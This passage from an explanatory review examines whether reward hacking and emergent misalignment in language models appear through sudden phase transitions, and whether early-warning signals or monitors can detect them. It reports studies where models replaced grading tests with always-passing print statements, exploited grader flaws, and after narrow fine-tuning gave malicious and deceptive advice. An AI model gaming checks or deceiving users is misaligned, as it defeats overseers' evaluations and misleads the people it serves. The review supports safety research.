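Giorlandino, De Giuli and Goldt (2026), in *Phase structure of the Random Language Model*, found a series of transitions in the limit where the number of hidden symbols N goes to infinity and the temperature ε falls so that x = ε ln N stays fixed. The hidden symbols stand for units such as noun phrases. Neighbouring symbols become correlated at x = 1, some symbols become more common than others at x = 1/2, and the text's entropy drops sharply at x = 1/8. This last transition is at ε = 0.034 for 40 symbols and falls only to 0.009 for a million. The logarithm makes the approach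 to the limit very slow, which explains why finite grammars show only crossovers.

The two results are compatible because they concern different limits. Whether the second limit describes language remains debatable. Nakaishi and Hukushima doubt that it does, because language expresses unlimited meanings with a finite set of symbols. Giorlandino and colleagues reply that features such as case, tense and gender multiply the number of symbols enormously.

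In *Phase transition on a context-sensitive random language model with short range interactions*, Toji, Takahashi and colleagues (2026) simulated a grammar whose rules depend on neighbouring symbols, using sentences of 16 to 4,096 symbols. Below a grammar temperature of about 0.24, correlations followed a power law at every temperature tested, not just at the threshold. They identify this as a Berezinskii–Kosterlitz–Thouless (BKT) transition, a type known from flat magnets whose spins can turn within a plane. It has no jump, so it is not first-order, but it also differs from an ordinary second-order transition because the system is critical throughout a whole phase rather than at a single point.

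Chains with only short-range interactions do not normally have phase transitions at equilibrium. Toji and colleagues suggest that this one does because the sentence grows from within, so symbols that are now far apart may once have been neighbours. They identify the transition as BKT mainly from the correlations and the Binder parameter. They also rescaled the susceptibility, but they used the formula for an ordinary critical point, and the correlation length at a BKT transition should grow faster than any power law.

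### Why this does not explain learned abilities

Changing the sampling temperature does not change the network's weights, so even a proven critical temperature would not show that training had passed through a transition. The temperature can still change a test score. Suppose an answer needs ten correct tokens and each correct token has a logit 3 higher than its only rival. The chance of a fully correct answer is then 62 per cent at T = 1 and 13 per cent at T = 2.

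Nakaishi and colleagues repeated their measurements during training. Fluctuations first grew with text length at step 128 of 143,000, when most low-temperature texts consisted of a single repeated token, such as "the the the". More varied loops followed at around step 1,000. The apparent transition is present long before the model can write well, so it is a poor marker of later abilities.

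## Do harmful behaviours appear through sudden transitions, and is there any warning?

Training can teach a network to do things its developers did not want. If such behaviour appeared through a phase transition, tests on smaller or less trained networks might show no sign of it. Most of the evidence concerns reward hacking, in which a network exploits a flaw in how it is scored, and emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of harmful example makes a language model behave badly in general.

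### Larger policies that block the traffic

In reinforcement learning, a network called a policy chooses actions, and training makes an action more likely if it leads to a high reward. The true goal is often hard to measure, so developers reward a proxy instead. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested nine flawed proxies in four simulated environments: road traffic, an epidemic, insulin treatment and the video game Riverraid. With five of the proxies, the true reward fell as the policies grew. The fall was sharp for three traffic proxies and one epidemic proxy, and Pan and colleagues called these four cases phase transitions.

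In one traffic example, the policy controls cars that join a motorway from a side road. The true goal is a short average journey time, but the proxy is average speed. Smaller policies let the cars join, which slows the other traffic a little. Larger policies stop them on the side road. Suppose 20 cars would all travel at 20 metres per second if the one waiting on the side road joined the other 19. If that car stays stopped and the others speed up to 24, the average speed rises to 22.8, even though the stopped car never arrives.

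Pan and colleagues use "phase transition" to mean little more than a threshold. They define phase transitions as "capability thresholds at which the agent's behavior qualitatively shifts", with a sharp fall in the true reward. As in most comparisons of language models, the number of parameters is both the control parameter and the system size, so a size test is impossible because the two can't be varied separately.

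A switch between strategies could still be a discontinuous transition in the zero-temperature sense that applies to deep linear networks. Suppose that letting the cars join always earns a proxy reward of 20, while blocking them earns 18 + c, where c measures how skilfully the policy can control them. Blocking becomes the better strategy when c exceeds 2. At that point the highest achievable proxy reward has a kink, and the true reward, which is not used in training, jumps. But Pan and colleagues report that the proxy reward also rose rapidly at the thresholds, which would not happen if the rewards of the two strategies simply crossed. Smaller policies may have failed to find a strategy that would already have earned them more. To test this, one could train a small policy to imitate the blocking strategy, then continue training it on the proxy reward and see whether it keeps blocking.

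Another experiment kept the policy's size fixed and varied how precisely it could control the cars. Finer control lowered the true reward but left the proxy reward roughly the same. Precision would be a better control parameter than network size, because researchers could repeat the experiment with networks of several sizes.

### How suddenly does reward hacking begin?

Several studies from 2026 track reward hacking in language models during training. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) let two small models rewrite the tests that graded their code. In the first ten or so steps, the models often rewrote the tests, but their own solutions failed the new versions too. They then returned to solving the problems. From about step 25, they replaced the tests with print statements that always passed, and this soon became their main behaviour. Both models followed this sequence with all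 five seeds.

Wu and Tang also limited how many correct solutions could contribute to each update. Successful hacking took over sooner when the limit was lower. On easier problems, one of the models never went back to hacking. The amount of reward available for real solutions is therefore a plausible control parameter, although nobody has shown that the outcome jumps at a particular value.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, used a language model as the grader and added a known flaw, such as a bonus for answers that praise themselves. Reward hacking appeared in six of eight settings, starting between training steps 68 and 478. In five of the six, the exploited feature became at least 40 per cent more common within the next 100 steps. They nevertheless describe the onset as "gradual rather than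 abrupt". They tried 12 definitions of when hacking started, and the results were within 14 steps of each other in four runs but 142 steps apart in the slowest run.

A feedback effect can explain such curves without a phase transition. A model that seldom tries a hack is seldom rewarded for it, but each success makes the next attempt more likely. In a simple version, the share x of answers that contain the hack grows at the rate kx(1 − x), which is the earlier equation for a sudden rise with an added constant k. Half of the answers contain the hack after a time

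ln[(1 − x₀)/x₀]/k,

where x₀ is the initial share. If x₀ is 1 per cent and k is 1, this takes 4.6 units of time. If x₀ is only 0.1 per cent but k is 2, it takes 3.5. A model that hacks less at the start can therefore reach the halfway point first.

In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) found such cases in 325 training runs on coding problems. The initial hacking rate did not determine when hacking reached half of all answers. The order of the problems, the learning rate and the number of attempts per problem also mattered, and repeated runs with the same settings differed. Hacking came earlier with more attempts per problem, perhaps because they make a rare hack easier to find. If a model hacks once in 1,000 attempts, a batch of 16 attempts has a 1.6 per cent chance of containing a hack, and a batch of 64 has a 6.2 per cent chance.

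Deng and colleagues then built a simulator that replaces the network with the probabilities of a correct answer, a hack or anything else on each problem. It draws simulated answers, then updates the probabilities with a rule fitted to ten real training runs of a model with 0.6 billion parameters. They used it to predict the onset of hacking in a model with 4 billion parameters under eight new combinations of settings. The typical error in the median onset was 11.3 per cent. Estimates based on five real runs of the larger model had an error of 23.5 per cent, because the onset varies so much between runs.

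Reward hacking can thus begin quickly and still be predictable. But the simulator needs a detector for the hack and earlier runs in which the hack occurred. It cannot predict hacks that use a loophole no model has yet exploited.

A low initial rate of hacking does not rule out a rapid rise later. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), only two of eight unmodified models learned to hack. After fine-tuning on data containing some hacks, models that had not learned to hack before still started near zero in reinforcement learning, but they learned within 100 steps, and hacking rates in two of them peaked at 80 to 90 per cent. In the small models, hacking started earlier when more of the fine-tuning data contained hacks.

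### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code without telling the user about the flaws. The model then gave malicious advice and deceptive answers on unrelated subjects. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) notes that models did not show this effect after training on secure code, or on insecure code presented as teaching material.

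The reported size of the effect depends on which questions are asked. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that Betley and colleagues found a misalignment rate of 20 per cent on eight questions chosen after the experiment, but 6 per cent on 48 questions chosen beforehand.

Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o and tested 12 open models. Only two, both with more than 200 billion parameters, became misaligned with both seeds. Three others did so with one seed. This suggests that large models are more susceptible, but two seeds per model are too few to establish a threshold size.

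Misalignment appeared late in fine-tuning. At the last checkpoint before it became detectable, the models had learned on average 93 per cent of the insecure-coding task. In one run of DeepSeek-V3.1, a model with 671 billion parameters, alignment barely changed until step 8 of 40 and then fell sharply. Qwen3-235B stayed aligned until step 24 with one seed and step 12 with the other.

Part of the delay could come from the test's limited sensitivity. Schreiber and Goldstein tested for a statistically significant difference between models trained on insecure and secure code, using 720 answers from each, scored from 0 to 10. If the scores had a standard deviation of 3, the test would miss a difference below about 0.3. That is small compared with the final differences of 3.1 and 4.4 for DeepSeek-V3.1, but more than a quarter of the final differences for Qwen3-235B.

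### The disputed transition

Edward Turner and colleagues (2025) reproduced emergent misalignment in a much simpler setting. They left the original weights unchanged and trained only a small addition to them, in the simplest case the product of two vectors. According to Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, they reported a sharp transition between aligned and misaligned behaviour. The evidence included a sudden turn in the path of the trained vectors. If v(t) is one of these vectors at step t, the turn is measured by the cosine of the angle between

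v(t − 5) − v(t) and v(t + 5) − v(t).

The cosine is −1 if the vector moves in a straight line and +1 if it reverses direction.

Rao and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-14B and risky financial advice. The model again became misaligned. The cosine spiked at around step 200, but the spike did not coincide with the change in the model's answers. In later rounds of training, the cosine rose and fell repeatedly, whether the model was becoming more aligned or less. They also found no clear spike in gradient size that matched the change in behaviour.

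This is good evidence against using the turn as a general sign of misalignment. A peak in the cosine may also only mean that steady learning has slowed, because the cosine is near −1 during steady learning but near 0 when a vector moves mostly at random and its successive movements are unrelated. Rao and colleagues excluded the smallest movements to reduce this problem. Even a real turn would describe the path of one training run and would not show that the equilibrium had changed.

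Rao and colleagues also looked for hysteresis by training models on harmful advice, then on safe advice, then on harmful advice again. They found that most of the apparent dependence on history came from the length of the answers. In the first experiment, just 40 safe examples greatly reduced the misalignment, and the models then resisted a second round of harmful training, but the safe answers were much longer than the harmful ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, the models became misaligned again.

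The scoring rule could also make the onset look more abrupt. An answer counted as misaligned if a grading model gave it less than 30 out of 100 for alignment and more than 50 for coherence. Suppose the alignment scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15. If their average falls steadily from 80 to 65, 50 and 35, the share below 30 rises from 0.04 per cent to 1, 9 and 37 per cent. Schaeffer and colleagues made a similar argument about emergent abilities, that a cut-off can make a smooth change look sudden.

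An order parameter can also be a description in plain English, such as how well an answer agrees with human values. Arnold and Lörch (2025) divided the effects of fine-tuning into several aspects of behaviour. Schreiber and Goldstein report that alignment made up only about 3 per cent of the total change and worsened last, after the largest changes in style and persona. Some methods look for any unusually fast change in a model's output, including the one Arnold and colleagues applied to sampling temperature. During this kind of fine-tuning, a peak in the rate of change might mostly reflect style.

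A discontinuous transition would also require two separate solutions. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) looked for a second solution by fine-tuning a model with different learning schedules. Among the strong runs, they found none that fitted the narrow task equally well and stayed better aligned. They also found that the model's internal activity before fine-tuning could predict how aligned its answers to particular questions would be afterwards. Neither result rules out a barrier between two solutions, but both are consistent with a change that builds on what the model has already learned.

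### What each kind of transition implies for warning

Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues (2009), in *Early-warning signals for critical transitions*, proposed that systems as different as ecosystems, financial markets and the climate may show similar signs before a sudden shift. *Tipping points and cascading transitions* lists the usual signs, which include slower recovery from disturbances, larger fluctuations and a stronger correlation between successive measurements.

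All three come from the flattening minimum that causes critical slowing down. If a system returns to its resting state at rate r while random disturbances push it away, its variance is proportional to 1/r, and the correlation between measurements one time unit apart is e^(−r). As r falls from 1 to 0.1, the variance increases tenfold and the correlation rises from 0.37 to 0.90.

Hagstrom and Levin (2021) noted in *Phase Transitions and the Theory of Early Warning Indicators for Critical Transitions* that many of the shifts researchers want to predict resemble discontinuous transitions, whereas these warning signs belong to continuous ones. In the earlier Landau example with a jump, a small disturbance around m = 0 lasts 4 units of time at r = 1/4, where the other state first appears. It lasts 5.3 units at the equilibrium transition, r = 3/16, where that state becomes the better one. Nothing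 about the disturbance's duration marks this transition.

A warning appears if the system stays in the old state until its barrier is about to vanish. Hagstrom and Levin therefore propose the spinodal, where the metastable state disappears, as the best counterpart of a tipping point. Strong noise can carry the system over the barrier much earlier and hide this warning.

| Kind of change | Signs beforehand | Reversing it |
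|---|---|---|
| Continuous transition | Slower recovery and larger fluctuations | The system returns along the same path |
| Discontinuous transition, triggered by noise | Possibly none; the old state can persist for a long time | The condition may have to go well past the original threshold |
| Discontinuous transition, delayed until the spinodal | Slower recovery and larger fluctuations near the spinodal | The condition has to go well past the original threshold, unless noise helps |
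| Growth from an unstable state, without a transition | Slow progress that test scores may not show | Depends on the training |

*Expecting the Unexpected* (Dakos, 2011) uses shallow lakes to explain why a shift can be hard to reverse. Water plants help keep a lake clear as nutrients build up, but above a certain nutrient level the plants die off and the water turns murky. Reducing the nutrients to just below that level does not restore the plants, because murky water prevents them from growing back. The equivalent experiment for emergent misalignment would raise the share of harmful training data in small steps, training the model until it settled at each step, and then lower the share in the same way. Switching between entirely harmful and entirely safe data, as Rao and colleagues did, cannot show whether misalignment appears and disappears at different shares of harmful data.

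The warning signs are also unreliable. *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis* (Jäger and Füllsack, 2019) identifies classes of systems that always show these signs without having a critical transition. *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (2012) notes that some sudden transitions may give no sign. Hagstrom and Levin add that researchers often choose warning thresholds using systems already known to have collapsed, which leads to false alarms in other systems.

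In neural networks, the fluctuations during training depend on the learning rate and the batch size, and Dong found that mini-batch noise does not behave like a true temperature. Lowering the learning rate may therefore reduce the fluctuations without making the network more stable. Slow learning is an ambiguous warning sign too, because a network also changes slowly near a saddle.

### Progress measures inside networks

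Much of the work on warnings in neural networks uses progress measures, internal quantities that change before the test score does. Most of this work is on grokking, where the new behaviour is harmless and researchers can reproduce it many times.

Xu (2026), in *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, measured how much the order of two training steps matters. Xu updated one copy of the network on mini-batch A and then B, updated another on B and then A, and compared the resulting weights. The two copies end up identical if the gradient is the same everywhere nearby, but they can differ if the loss is curved. In small transformers that learned to follow simple commands or track nested brackets, the difference between the copies grew before the network generalised in all 26 runs where Xu could date both the growth and the generalisation.

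The measure gives a long warning but a vague date. In the slowest runs, the signal appeared after only 3 to 10 per cent of the time to generalisation. For the command task, Xu fitted the formula

warning time = 0.149 × (step of generalisation)^1.18.

The formula gives about 140,000 steps of warning for a network that generalises at step 115,000, the slowest in that experiment. This is longer than the run itself, so the formula cannot hold for very slow runs. Another measure, based on how much the weight changes lie along one direction, gave a warning on the bracket task, but on the command task it changed only after the network had generalised.

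Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*, tracked how evenly a network's internal activity is spread over the available directions. If p₁, …, p_d are the shares of the variation along d independent directions, the measure is

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + … + p_d ln p_d)/ln d.

H is 1 if activity varies equally in all directions and 0 if it varies in only one. In transformers learning modular arithmetic, H fell below about 0.61 before the model generalised in all ten seeds, on average 1,020 steps earlier. With 128 directions, an H of 0.61 corresponds to activity spread evenly over about 19 of them.

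When Truong and colleagues stopped H from falling, the network generalised about 5,000 steps later than it otherwise did, so generalisation seems to depend on something that H reflects. But H also fell in simpler networks that never generalised, which would be a false alarm. The threshold was different for another task, and forecasts made with H had a margin of error of plus or minus 6,000 steps. *Information-Theoretic Progress Measures reveal Grokking is an Emergent Phase Transition* (2024) reports a related signal in networks without attention, where early peaks in how much information groups of neurons carry jointly can predict whether grokking occurs.

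These measures only have to detect a solution that is already developing on the plateau, so they can work without a phase transition.

To study reward hacking, Wu and Tang compared a model's internal activity on sentences about taking shortcuts with its activity on similar sentences without shortcuts. The difference gave a direction along which they could score answers. A randomly chosen hacking answer scored higher than a randomly chosen non-hacking answer 97 per cent of the time. However, the score rose together with the hacking rate, so this is evidence that the method can detect hacking, but not that it can give early warning.

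### Extrapolation and its limits

Pan and colleagues argue that "trend extrapolation alone is not enough" to keep AI systems safe. A developer who saw the smaller traffic policies improve would have had no reason to expect the larger ones to block the road. Pan and colleagues recommend methods for finding new behaviour inside a network before it affects the results.

The opposing view is that a better measure can restore the trend. In the simple model of reward hacking, the hacking rate x follows an S-shaped curve, but ln[x/(1 − x)] rises in a straight line. If the rate doubled from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent in 10 steps, this line would predict a rate of 50 per cent about 90 steps later. However, detecting the doubling would take about 20,000 answers at each point. A developer would then expect about 20 hacks at the first point and 40 at the second, which is just enough to distinguish growth from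 chance.

The forecast also assumes that the growth rate stays the same. In Wu and Tang's experiments, attempts to rewrite the tests became less common before the successful version took over. A developer who extrapolated from the first 20 steps would have predicted that hacking would disappear. A smooth measure helps predict later behaviour only if developers already know how the two are related, as Deng and colleagues did after observing similar runs.

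Warning would be even more limited if a network had to escape over a barrier, because researchers could estimate the risk of a switch but not its date. If the average wait is 10,000 steps, the chance of a switch in the next 1,000 is always about 9.5 per cent, however many steps have already passed. Ersoy and Wiesner predict that deeper networks have higher barriers and so take longer to switch, which would make a short test of a deep network especially misleading. There is no comparable evidence yet that reward hacking or emergent misalignment begins in this way.

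If forecasting fails, developers have to detect the change after it starts. Pan and colleagues tried to do this by comparing each policy's actions with those of a smaller, trusted policy. The best result was 89 per cent on one task, where 50 per cent is chance, but every method scored below 60 per cent on at least one task. Wang and colleagues found that two monitors examining training steps one at a time missed hacking in three of six runs. A language-model agent that compared early and late steps found it in all six and dated the onset to within 20 steps on average, but only after the hacking had appeared in the training logs.
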